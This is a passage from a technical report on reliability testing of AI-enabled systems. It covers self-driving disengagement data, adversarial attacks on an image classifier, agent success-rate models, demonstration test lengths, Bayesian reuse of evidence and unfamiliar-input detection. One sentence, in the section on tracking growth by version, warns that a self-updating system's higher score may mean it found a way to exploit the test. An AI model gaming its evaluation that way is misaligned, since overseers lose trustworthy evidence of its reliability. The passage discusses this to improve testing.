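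Other disengagements may involve no failure. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, and the reports often don't contain enough detail to exclude such cases. Merkel points out that if regulators set a maximum disengagement rate, a company might tell its drivers not to intervene in marginal situations.

A study that Merkel discusses found that Waymo's accidents per mile stayed level through 2017 while disengagements became rarer. Merkel replies that safety drivers had probably prevented many accidents in the early years and that other motorists caused some of those that did happen. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that nobody had established how closely disengagements track the accidents a car would have without its safety driver.

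### An image classifier under attack

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows the right answer for every input. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) introduces DR-AIR, a public repository that holds data of this kind along with the California records. It also includes reports of AI incidents, 72 of which concern reliability. Of those 72, 29 involve deaths or injuries. Researchers can use these reports to study causes but not to estimate a failure rate, because the reports don't record exposure.

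One of the laboratory datasets comes from *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2025). According to Zheng and colleagues, Faddi's team trained a neural network to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, into ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. The team trained the network on 50,000 of the images until it reached a set accuracy, for instance 70 percent.

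The team then attacked the network with altered versions of the remaining photographs. One method, the fast gradient sign method, works like training in reverse. It calculates how the loss L would change with each pixel x and moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that makes the loss worse:

new x = old x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The other method, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. After each attack, the team counted the misclassified images, retrained the network with the altered images included, and attacked again, for about 30 rounds. This resembles test-analyze-fix, with an attack as the test and retraining as the fix.

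To model the misclassifications, the team used growth models that allow for the conditions in each round. The general formula simplifies to

m(t) = ω · (1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_t), where q_l = (1 − h_l)^(g_l)

Here m(t) is the expected number of failures found by round t, and ω is the expected total if testing never stopped. The baseline chance of discovering a given failure in round l is h_l, and g_l raises or lowers that chance depending on the strength and type of attack and the learning rate used in retraining. If h is 0.1 and g is 1 in every round, ten rounds of testing reveal 65 percent of ω. If stronger attacks raise g to 2, ten rounds reveal 88 percent.

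Pan and colleagues report that the models tracked the failures better with these conditions included. This result is useful to defense testers, who also change the severity of their tests between phases. Test accuracy did not improve steadily with retraining and sometimes fell before recovering.

The finite total ω is hard to interpret, however, because the classifier can get the same photograph wrong in round 3 and again in round 20, after several retrainings. If it settled at 500 errors a round, the total would reach 15,000 after 30 rounds and 150,000 after 300, and would keep growing without limit. The formula can fit the first 30 rounds and still mispredict later ones. The rounds also test the network on adversarial inputs, so the counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

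### Errors that spread between modules

A self-driving car's perception software has several modules. One may detect objects in the camera image, another may estimate their positions in three dimensions, and a third may locate the car itself. An error in one module can cause errors in the others, but standard growth models assume that failure modes are independent.

Fenglian Pan, Yinwei Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Reliability Modeling for Perception Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They used a driving simulator, injected errors into these three modules under different weather conditions and recorded the errors that followed. Because they had injected the original errors themselves, they knew where the trouble began. Pan and colleagues, a separate team, give the model as

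λ_m(t) = λ⁰_m(t) + Σ λ_(m,n)(t), summed over the other modules n

The first term is the rate at which module m independently makes errors. The other terms add the errors that recent errors in other modules trigger. Poisson models that treated each module separately, with either a constant or a changing rate, fitted the simulated errors less well than this model.

The difference matters when engineers decide what to fix. Suppose the camera module makes two errors an hour. The positioning module makes one an hour of its own, and each camera error causes another half an error there on average. Both modules then show two errors an hour, for a total of four. Halving the camera module's errors would reduce the total to 2.5, because the positioning module would improve too. Halving the positioning module's own errors would reduce it only to 3.5. An analyst who treats the modules as independent would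 expect a total of three in either case.

The simulation gives good evidence that errors can spread in this way, but it doesn't show how often they do on the road, because the researchers chose which errors to inject and when. To estimate the rate, a company would need to log errors in every module of its cars, including errors that never led to a disengagement.

### A constant failure rate for AI agents

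*Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a simpler model, in which an AI agent working through a long task has a constant chance of failing per minute. Ord based the model on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of task AI systems can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it, so exposure in this model is human working time, which may differ greatly from the time the agent takes.

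This is the constant-failure-rate formula for a truck or radar in another form. If T is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is T·ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32T. The model does not account for an agent that notices its mistakes and recovers.

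METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, are far from the ratio expected under a constant failure rate. On METR's original set of tasks, the 50 percent length was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80 percent length was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent length would have been 93 minutes.

METR doesn't read these lengths directly off the results, though. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

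S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where b sets how steeply success declines. A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to b = 0.58.

| Task length for a skilled person | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve with b = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

The choice of curve explains only part of the gap. If an agent has a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length at least halves the odds of success, so a logistic curve fitted to plentiful data from that agent would have a b of at least 1 and a ratio of at least 0.25. The flatter curve for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that its results don't follow one constant rate across all the tasks.

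Failures could still follow a constant rate that differs from task to task. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, because one is routine programming and the other requires an unusual tool. Suppose the agent has a 50 percent chance of success at 30 minutes on half the tasks and at 20 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Across the whole set, its success rate is 80 percent at about 21 minutes and 50 percent at just under two hours, a ratio of 0.18. A wider spread of failure rates lowers the ratio further. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, as the Army's planning model assumes for hardware failure modes, a ratio of 0.09 requires a standard deviation about twice the mean.

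A failure rate that falls as the agent gets further into a task would flatten the curve in the same way. Testers therefore can't tell from success rates at different task lengths whether the failure rate changes during a task or stays constant within each task but is higher for hard tasks than easy ones. To find out, they would have to run the agent many times on the same task and record when each run went wrong.

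Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of conversations that gives some evidence against a constant failure rate. In it, Li, Krishnan and Padman measured how many turns a language model lasted under hostile questioning before it contradicted itself. An abrupt shift in meaning during the conversation sharply raised the risk of failure, which a constant rate per turn would not account for. But a hostile conversation differs from a programming task, so the result doesn't settle whether Ord's model works for the agents METR tests.

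### From a good fit to a useful forecast

The forecasting tests on California's data support using growth models mainly for short-range planning. The tests can't establish that fixing faults made disengagements rarer, because the public records don't link disengagements to software versions. During Merkel's study period, Waymo was also testing on a private track and in simulation, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which didn't require companies to report disengagements.

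None of these studies used military data; their failure data came from public roads, small photographs, a driving simulator, conversations and computer tasks. A road fleet also accumulates far more exposure than most weapons tests. Waymo's cars drove 2.7 million miles in two years, while the hypothetical drone flew for 600 hours.

A defense program could still run a better test than any of these, because it already files a report on each failure and can record the exact exposure and software version. The drone's 12 hardware failures would be too few for the forecasting method that Zhao and colleagues used, but its detector's 204 misses might be enough. Testers would have to log each truck the drone passed, predict the number of encounters before the next miss, and check those predictions separately after every retraining.

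## How much testing it takes to demonstrate a reliability requirement

Before the armed forces buy a system, testers need both a growth curve and evidence that its reliability has reached the required level. In a demonstration test, they keep the design fixed, run the system for a set time and accept it only if it fails no more than an agreed number of times.

### A test with no failures

Suppose that a drone must have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least M hours. If its true MTBF is exactly M and its failure rate is constant, its chance of running for T hours without failing is exp(−T/M). Testers choose T to make this chance small. Setting it to 10 percent gives 90 percent confidence, and for any confidence C,

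T = −ln(1 − C) × M

A test with no failures has to last 1.6 times the required mean time between failures to demonstrate the requirement at 80 percent confidence, 2.3 times at 90 percent and 3.0 times at 95 percent. If the requirement for a drone is 50 hours, it has to fly for 80, 115 or 150 hours without a failure.

A test at 90 percent confidence passes a drone that falls short of the requirement at most one time in ten. The chance that a passing drone meets the requirement also depends on how reliable such drones usually are, so it isn't necessarily 90 percent.

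Testing quickly becomes impractical as the requirement rises. To demonstrate with 90 percent confidence that the Air Force's long-range radar meets the 6,800-hour mean mentioned earlier, one radar would have to run for almost two years without a critical failure.

For a detector, testers can count encounters instead of hours. To show with confidence C that a detector misses each truck with probability at most p, they need n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) encounters without a miss. At 95 percent confidence, the detector must find 59 trucks in a row to show that it finds at least 95 percent of them, and 299 in a row to show that it finds at least 99 percent.

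### Allowing for failures

A drone that is much better than its requirement can still fail once through bad luck. If testers decide beforehand to accept one failure, T has to satisfy

exp(−T/M) × (1 + T/M) = 1 − C

At 90 percent confidence, allowing one failure lengthens the test from 2.3M to 3.9M hours. Testers can't start with the shorter test and switch to the longer one only after a failure, because a poor drone would then have two ways to pass. A drone with an MTBF of M would pass about 15 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

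The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that isn't reliable enough, and the producer's risk is the chance that a good system fails the test. The table gives the chance of passing when testers limit the buyer's risk to 10 percent.

| Failures allowed | Test length | True MTBF = M | True MTBF = 2M | True MTBF = 3M | True MTBF = 5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3M | 10% | 32% | 46% | 63% |
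| 1 | 3.9M | 10% | 42% | 63% | 82% |
| 2 | 5.3M | 10% | 50% | 74% | 91% |
| 5 | 9.3M | 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

A drone with twice the required MTBF fails the shortest test about two times in three. It would need an MTBF about 22 times the requirement to have a 90 percent chance of passing. Longer tests reduce the producer's risk of having a good drone rejected without increasing the buyer's risk.

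### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that some software needs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains that some requirements are so strict that gaining enough confidence from failure-free operation would take an infeasible amount of testing.

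A common target for the most critical functions of an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop.

If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally plausible, then after T failure-free hours the chance that the system will run for another s hours without failing is T/(T + s). So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

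The best-known application to learned components is the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It used as its benchmark the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

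That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the same rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common, a few million failure-free miles would be enough.

### What driverless mileage has made possible

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles about a week later.

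This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because the miles included a death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car killed the rider, according to the Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The national death rate also includes crashes like this, whoever is at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

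The mileage is enough to compare rates of more common events. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at its benchmark rate for human drivers. Even the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

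Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that testing before release couldn't settle the question of deaths, and Kalra was right that widespread deployment would be the real test. Most weapons programs can't collect evidence this way. Their situation is closer to Singapore's. According to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads*, 30 vehicles there covered 189,300 kilometers in the first nine months of 2026 without an accident that caused injury or death. Dividing by 3 gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 63,000 kilometers per such accident. American drivers average about 2 million kilometers per reported injury, so this record can't show that the vehicles are even a tenth as safe as American drivers.

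### A thousand hours over five versions

Waymo's total also combines many software versions. Suppose a program tests five versions of a detector for 200 hours each, retrains it between tests and records no failures. Dividing all 1,000 hours by 2.3 gives a 90 percent lower bound on the MTBF of about 434 hours. But the troops will use the last version, and its 200 hours alone support a bound of about 87 hours.

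If the five versions have failure rates ρ₁ to ρ₅, the chance of recording no failures is

exp(−200 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄ + ρ₅))

The 1,000 hours therefore put an upper limit on the average failure rate of the five versions. Applying the bound of 434 hours to the last version requires knowing that its failure rate is no higher than this average, which is true if retraining never makes the detector worse.

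Suppose instead that the first four versions have an MTBF of 10,000 hours, and the last retraining cuts it to 300. The program would still record no failures 47 percent of the time. Each time, the testers would wrongly conclude with 90 percent confidence that the last version has an MTBF of at least 434 hours.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing. Giving less weight to a past failure after engineers fix its cause also calls for caution. The National Research Council describes two methods that do this, which analysts have used for certain missiles. In simulations, both methods greatly overestimated reliability, especially when the missiles were improving only slightly.

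For a detector, testers can avoid flying every hour again by running the recorded video from the first 800 hours through the last version. If that version also makes no errors on the video, those hours become direct evidence about its reliability. This works only if the developers have not trained or adjusted the detector on that video and the testers know where the trucks were. It doesn't work for a learned component that steers, because a different decision would have changed what the camera recorded next.

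### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers who can't repeat earlier hours of testing can use Bayesian inference to give those hours partial credit. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises the probability of the rates that make the test results likely. But when there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and assessors rarely have evidence to justify a particular shape.

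Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* presents a version in which the assessor mainly has to state a probability θ that the failure rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that the true rate is at or below the required rate, p.

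With no failures in n miles, the worst prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at the required rate, p, or a hair above it. The confidence after the test is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and his coauthors prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's statement gives a lower value. This guarantee holds only if the statement is justified and every mile has the same independent chance of failure.

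In their example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. The table gives the miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence. The figures for the 10 and 90 percent beliefs are theirs, and the others are calculated with the same formula.

| Belief before testing that the car meets the goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
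| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The method needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles with a 90 percent prior belief, and far more with a 10 percent belief. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no test, so the reduction in testing is only as justified as the evidence for the belief. Zhao and his coauthors suggest that this evidence could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car without using machine learning. They also suggest checking how often earlier systems that passed similar verification turned out to be safe.

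The saving is more useful for modest requirements. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours with 95 percent confidence takes 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours would need only about 830 hours.

The method can also require more testing than usual. With 43 deaths on record, supporting the same claim takes about 79 billion miles with this method and 6.4 billion with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The method also can't support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives.

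### Partial credit for earlier versions

To reuse evidence after a change, the assessor also states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100 percent, the old miles count in full, so in the self-driving example, 69 million miles on the old version would be enough for the new one. At 99 percent, the new version needs another 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 percent, about 170 million.

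The same formula applies to the detector with 1,000 failure-free hours. For simplicity, suppose that its first four versions were a single old version with 800 hours, and that the assessor is 90 percent sure the old version's MTBF was at least 4,340 hours, ten times the claim.

| Belief that the last version is no worse | Confidence that its MTBF is at least 434 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.6% |
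| 99% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 89.7% |
| 80% | 80.3% |

A little doubt about retraining soon outweighs the evidence from the 800 hours on the old version. More of those hours would not remove the doubt, because they are evidence only about the system before retraining. The regressions described earlier make high values of φ hard to justify without directly comparing the two versions.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the same idea to a change of surroundings, using the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They were 90 percent confident that summer was no more dangerous, partly because they assumed that 9 percent of summer scenarios were adverse, compared with 14 percent in winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120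 summer ones. They kept the software fixed and left updates for later work.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined failure logs that count errors without distinguishing false alarms from misses. They found that using such logs conservatively could still lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### Conditions that never came up

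All of these bounds apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. If every encounter is a random draw from actual use, testers can at least limit how common an absent condition is. Suppose that a share q of trucks has camouflage netting. The chance that none of n random trucks has it is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 5 percent gives

q ≈ 3/n

If none of the 2,400 trucks the drone passed had netting, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.125 percent of trucks in use have it. Even if the detector missed every truck with netting, its overall miss rate would rise by no more than about 0.125 percentage points.

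The bound applies only while the drone is used under the same conditions as in the test. If an enemy covers 80 percent of the trucks afterward, the bound no longer applies, although the calculation was correct for the old conditions. The encounters also have to be random. If the drone passed the same 40 parked trucks 60 times each, it sampled 40 trucks, not 2,400, and the bound is closer to 7 percent.

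Testers also have to name the condition before they look at the data. They can name a list of conditions, such as netting, cut branches and snow, and apply the 3/n bound to their combined share if none of them appeared in the sample. But they can't apply it to "everything that didn't appear", because that category depends on the sample and its combined share may be much larger than 3/n.

Waymo's good record against its human benchmark provides no direct evidence about freeway driving, because the benchmark covers only surface streets. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*.

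### The argument from many rare conditions

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that once developers have dealt with the common problems, rare ones can account for most of the remaining risk because there are so many of them. Each may be too rare to find in testing, even though together they still cause many failures.

Two hypothetical detectors each fail once in 1,000 encounters. The first has 10 failure modes, each with a rate of one in 10,000 encounters. The second has 100,000 failure modes, each with a rate of one in 100 million. Developers test each detector for a million encounters and perfectly fix every failure mode they see. They see each of the first detector's modes about 100 times and eliminate them all. The second detector also fails about 1,000 times, but nearly every failure has a different cause. Fixing all the causes they see removes only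 1 percent of the failure rate, and halving the rate would take about 69 million encounters.

A failure log can help engineers tell these cases apart. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts the chance that the next encounter causes a new kind of failure at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. For the second detector this is about 990 in a million, almost its whole failure rate. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds, which is a matter of judgment for a learned component.

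The public evidence from Waymo supports only part of the argument. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's view that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Waymo's cars have continued to have specific weaknesses despite a good average safety record. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes two recalls that Waymo filed on the same day in November 2026. One followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision. The other followed a crash in which a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and drove on.

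But roadworks are not rare, and Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to improve how its cars handled them. About half of the injury crashes in Waymo's figures are ordinary front-to-rear collisions. This is weak evidence against Koopman, because the type of collision doesn't show what caused it. However, no public data show that rare conditions cause most of the remaining injuries.

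The argument is also weaker if one correction can fix many rare conditions at once. For example, a network trained on one kind of netting may also get better at finding trucks under others. If each correction to the second detector also fixed 50 other failure modes at random, its failure rate would fall by about 40 percent over the million encounters instead of 1 percent.

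## Reliability methods adapted to learned components

Standard reliability formulas can give misleading results when some errors never go away, when conditions of use change, or when each retraining produces a new system. Statisticians and engineers have adapted the formulas for these cases, and the Pentagon has written its own rules for testing AI.

### A growth curve with a floor

Under the Crow-AMSAA model, mean time between failures (MTBF) rises as long as testers keep testing and fixing. A learned component may instead reach a point where its remaining errors come from the limits of its sensors or training data, and further debugging doesn't help. In 1990, Bastani and Chen proposed a model for this situation. As Hong and colleagues describe it, failures come from two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate for errors that developers can remove and one with a fixed rate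 for errors they can't.

If the falling rate follows the power law, the total failure intensity is

ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1) + μ

where μ is the fixed rate. The first term shrinks toward zero as testing continues, so the MTBF can never exceed 1/μ.

Suppose an unmanned truck with learned steering has been tested for 1,000 hours. Its correctable faults now cause a failure every 200 hours, with β = 0.5, and its permanent errors cause one every 400 hours. The last column of the table gives the forecast of an analyst who doesn't know about the permanent errors and fits an ordinary power law to the first 1,000 hours.

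| Test hours | MTBF from correctable faults alone | Actual MTBF, with the floor | Forecast from an ordinary power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 133 | 144 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 200 | 267 |
| 16,000 | 800 | 267 | 494 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 333 | 1,115 |
| Limit | None | 400 | None |

The analyst's estimate of the current MTBF is only 8 percent too high, but the forecasts get steadily worse. If the truck must reach an MTBF of 300 hours, the ordinary curve predicts about 5,200 hours of testing, but the truck will need 36,000. The analyst cannot see this in the first 1,000 hours, because the truck fails only 12 or 13 times and the two curves of expected failures never differ by more than 0.2.

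The model is therefore more useful for explaining why growth has stalled than for predicting when it will. To estimate μ early, engineers would have to sort failures into those they can remove and those they can't. They already do something similar with A-modes, the failure modes that managers decide to leave alone. But they can't tell from a missed truck whether more training data would have helped. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, the misses under camouflage might have looked permanent until the team trained the detector on artificial camouflage, which removed many of them.

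The floor on the failure rate can also rise. Suppose that the unmanned truck's permanent errors happen only on unfamiliar terrain, at a rate of 0.025 an hour, and that it spends 10 percent of its time there. These errors then cause one failure every 400 hours on average. If a new war raises that share to 50 percent, the highest possible MTBF drops from 400 to 80 hours. A truck that had reached an MTBF of 267 hours after 16,000 hours of testing would fall to 73 hours.

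### Estimates by condition

Testers can also adapt the Nelson model for conventional software by using terrain, weather and camouflage in place of types of program input. They estimate the failure probability in each condition, then average these probabilities, weighted by each condition's share of use. If the assumed shares are wrong, correcting them by moving a share δ of total use from condition i to condition j changes the estimate by δ·(p_j − p_i), where p_i and p_j are the failure probabilities in those conditions.

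Suppose a drone's detector misses 5 percent of trucks in the open desert, 40 percent in a snowy forest and 50 percent under netting in the desert. Testers can divide 1,200 encounters among the three conditions in the same proportions as the planned profile, or test each condition 400 times. The margins in the table are for 95 percent confidence.

| | Planned profile | After the enemy adds netting |
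|---|---|---|
| Share in desert, forest, netting | 85%, 10%, 5% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Overall miss rate | 10.8% | 28.8% |
| Margin if tests follow the planned profile | ±1.6 points | ±5.8 points |
| Margin if tests are equally divided | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points |

The wrong profile causes an error of 18 points, far more than the margin of error from chance in either test. Testers can correct this by changing the weights if they have enough data on netting, but if they followed the planned profile, they tested only 60 trucks under netting. Dividing the encounters equally makes the estimate only slightly less precise if the plan is right, and much better if it's wrong.

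The method can't correct for a condition nobody listed. The conditions also have to be narrow enough that the failure probability doesn't vary much within each one. For example, "netting" may include a coarse mesh that the detector handles well and a fine mesh that it handles badly. But dividing conditions more finely soon leaves too few tests for each, since the terrain, weather, lighting, camouflage and viewing angles in the earlier example make 28,800 combinations.

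Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists it as a possible technique. In the example, testers need at least 120 scenes to include every pair, such as snow with netting or netting with a low viewing angle, and 144 well-chosen scenes are enough. Testers could still miss a failure that requires snow, netting and a low angle together. Covering every group of three would take at least 960 scenes. Testers also have to apply the weighting formula to the results to get a failure rate, because the test scenes don't occur equally often in use.

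### The SMART framework and accelerated tests

Hong and colleagues organize this kind of work in a framework called SMART, which stands for structure, metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. Engineers first divide the system into hardware and software and trace how these interact with each other and their surroundings. They then choose what to measure, find out why the system fails, fit a statistical model and plan tests that will produce useful data. SMART is a checklist and doesn't itself produce a reliability estimate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that no universal measure of reliability exists for algorithms, although event rates suit many complete systems.

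The metric used can affect the choice of remedy. Pan and colleagues suggest running an AI agent several times on the same task and recording how often every run succeeds. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 percent of runs. The first fails at random, so it completes all of eight runs on only 43 percent of tasks. The second always fails on one task in ten and never on the others, so it completes all eight on 90 percent of tasks. Retrying would help the first agent but not the second, which has a performance limitation or a fault that someone needs to find.

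For test planning, Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated tests, which produce failures faster than normal use. Testers can run more tasks per day, feed the system damaged or adversarial inputs, or impose bad weather and broken tools. Hardware engineers may similarly run a circuit hot to age it faster, then use a formula based on the material's physics to convert the results to normal temperatures.

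A learned component sometimes allows a similar conversion. If 5 percent of trucks in use have netting but half the trucks in a test do, testers will see misses under netting ten times as often as they would in use, and they can correct for this by weighting the results by how common netting actually is. They can't do this for pixel changes that an attacker might make, because nobody knows how often those will occur. An attack test can reveal a weakness and show whether a safeguard works, but it can't by itself provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

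### Tracking growth by version

Pan and colleagues treat each retraining as a repair and compare failures before and after it. This requires a log that links every failure to the software version, the exposure and the corrective action. They also propose a reliability case, a written argument for relying on a system, which covers the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, test evidence and limits, as well as the events that would make the evidence out of date. When developers change the model, its data or its tools, they must document the change and retest whatever it affects.

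A detailed log can make the comparison much more precise. In the earlier example, the old detector missed 204 of 2,400 trucks and the retrained one missed 180. If these results came from separate sets of flights, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. But if testers ran both versions on the same recorded video, they could ignore the trucks on which the versions agreed and compare only the rest.

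Suppose the new version found 24 trucks the old one missed and lost none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all 24 would go the same way only about once in 8 million tests. If the new version instead found 100 and lost 76, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time under the same assumption. Only the first result is convincing evidence of improvement.

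The log has to record conditions as well as versions. Suppose testers flew the detector from the snow example over a route with 90 percent desert before retraining, and over equal shares of desert and forest afterward. The overall miss rate would rise from 8.5 to 14 percent even though retraining improved the detector, since the old version would have missed 22.5 percent on the second route. Pan and colleagues include conditions as variables in the growth model so that analysts can separate the effect of an update from that of a change in conditions.

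Letting evidence expire protects against crediting an old version's record to a new one, but it can leave a program with very little evidence. A drone needs 115 failure-free hours to demonstrate an MTBF of 50 hours with 90 percent confidence. If the fleet flies 40 hours a week and developers retrain the detector every two weeks, no version flies more than 80 hours, so the fleet would never demonstrate the requirement, however reliable it was. Tracking components separately helps, because retraining the detector doesn't invalidate evidence about the engine, but within the detector it's much harder to tell which old results an update has affected.

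The problem is more severe for systems that update themselves. Pan and colleagues propose treating each retained update as a new version, with independent tests and human approval for important changes. They warn that a higher score after an update may mean only that the system has found a way to exploit the test.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a separate check that measures how much each input differs from the training data and alerts a person when the difference is large. With this check, a failure such as a missed truck, which normally leaves no trace, may leave a record that testers can count.

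For example, the training data for the two-weight detector described earlier contain only sunny trucks, with outline and shadow values of (1, 2), and empty ground, with values of (0, 0). A simple check calculates the distance from each new patch to the nearer of these two points.

| Patch | Outline, shadow | Detector's score | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in sun | 1, 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
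| Half-hidden truck in sun | 0.4, 2 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Truck under cloud | 1, 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Boulder in sun | 0, 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Boulder with a very dark shadow | 0, 4 | 0.9998 | 2.2 |

The detector is wrong about the last three patches, and a check with its limit at 0.8 flags all of them. It flags the very dark boulder most strongly, although the detector gives that boulder its highest score. If the engineers lower the limit to 0.5, the check also flags the half-hidden truck, which the detector found without help.

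Real pictures are harder to compare because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Engineers therefore often compare the network's internal values instead, but these may leave out the feature that makes an input unfamiliar. A network that measured only shadows would give the truck under cloud the same value as empty ground, so the check would find nothing unusual.

False alarms limit how useful the check is. Suppose it flags 90 percent of unfamiliar scenes and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one scene in ten is unfamiliar. The detector alone misses 40 percent of trucks in unfamiliar scenes and 5 percent in familiar ones, or 85 of every 1,000 trucks. If an analyst finds every truck in the flagged pictures, misses fall to 47, of which 43 are in familiar scenes, where the check rarely helps.

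The analyst also has to look at flagged pictures of empty ground. If the drone sees a new scene every ten seconds and passes four trucks an hour, the check raises about 49 alerts an hour and saves one truck every six and a half hours, or about 320 alerts for each truck saved. An analyst with that workload may well start to ignore the alerts.

If testers count referrals separately from errors, they find that the system in this example refers 13.5 percent of trucks to a person and misses 5.4 percent of the trucks it doesn't refer.

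The alerts can also help update the operational profile. If the check flags a share d of unfamiliar scenes and a share a of familiar ones, and f is the share it flags in the field, then the share of scenes that are unfamiliar is

u = (f − a)/(d − a)

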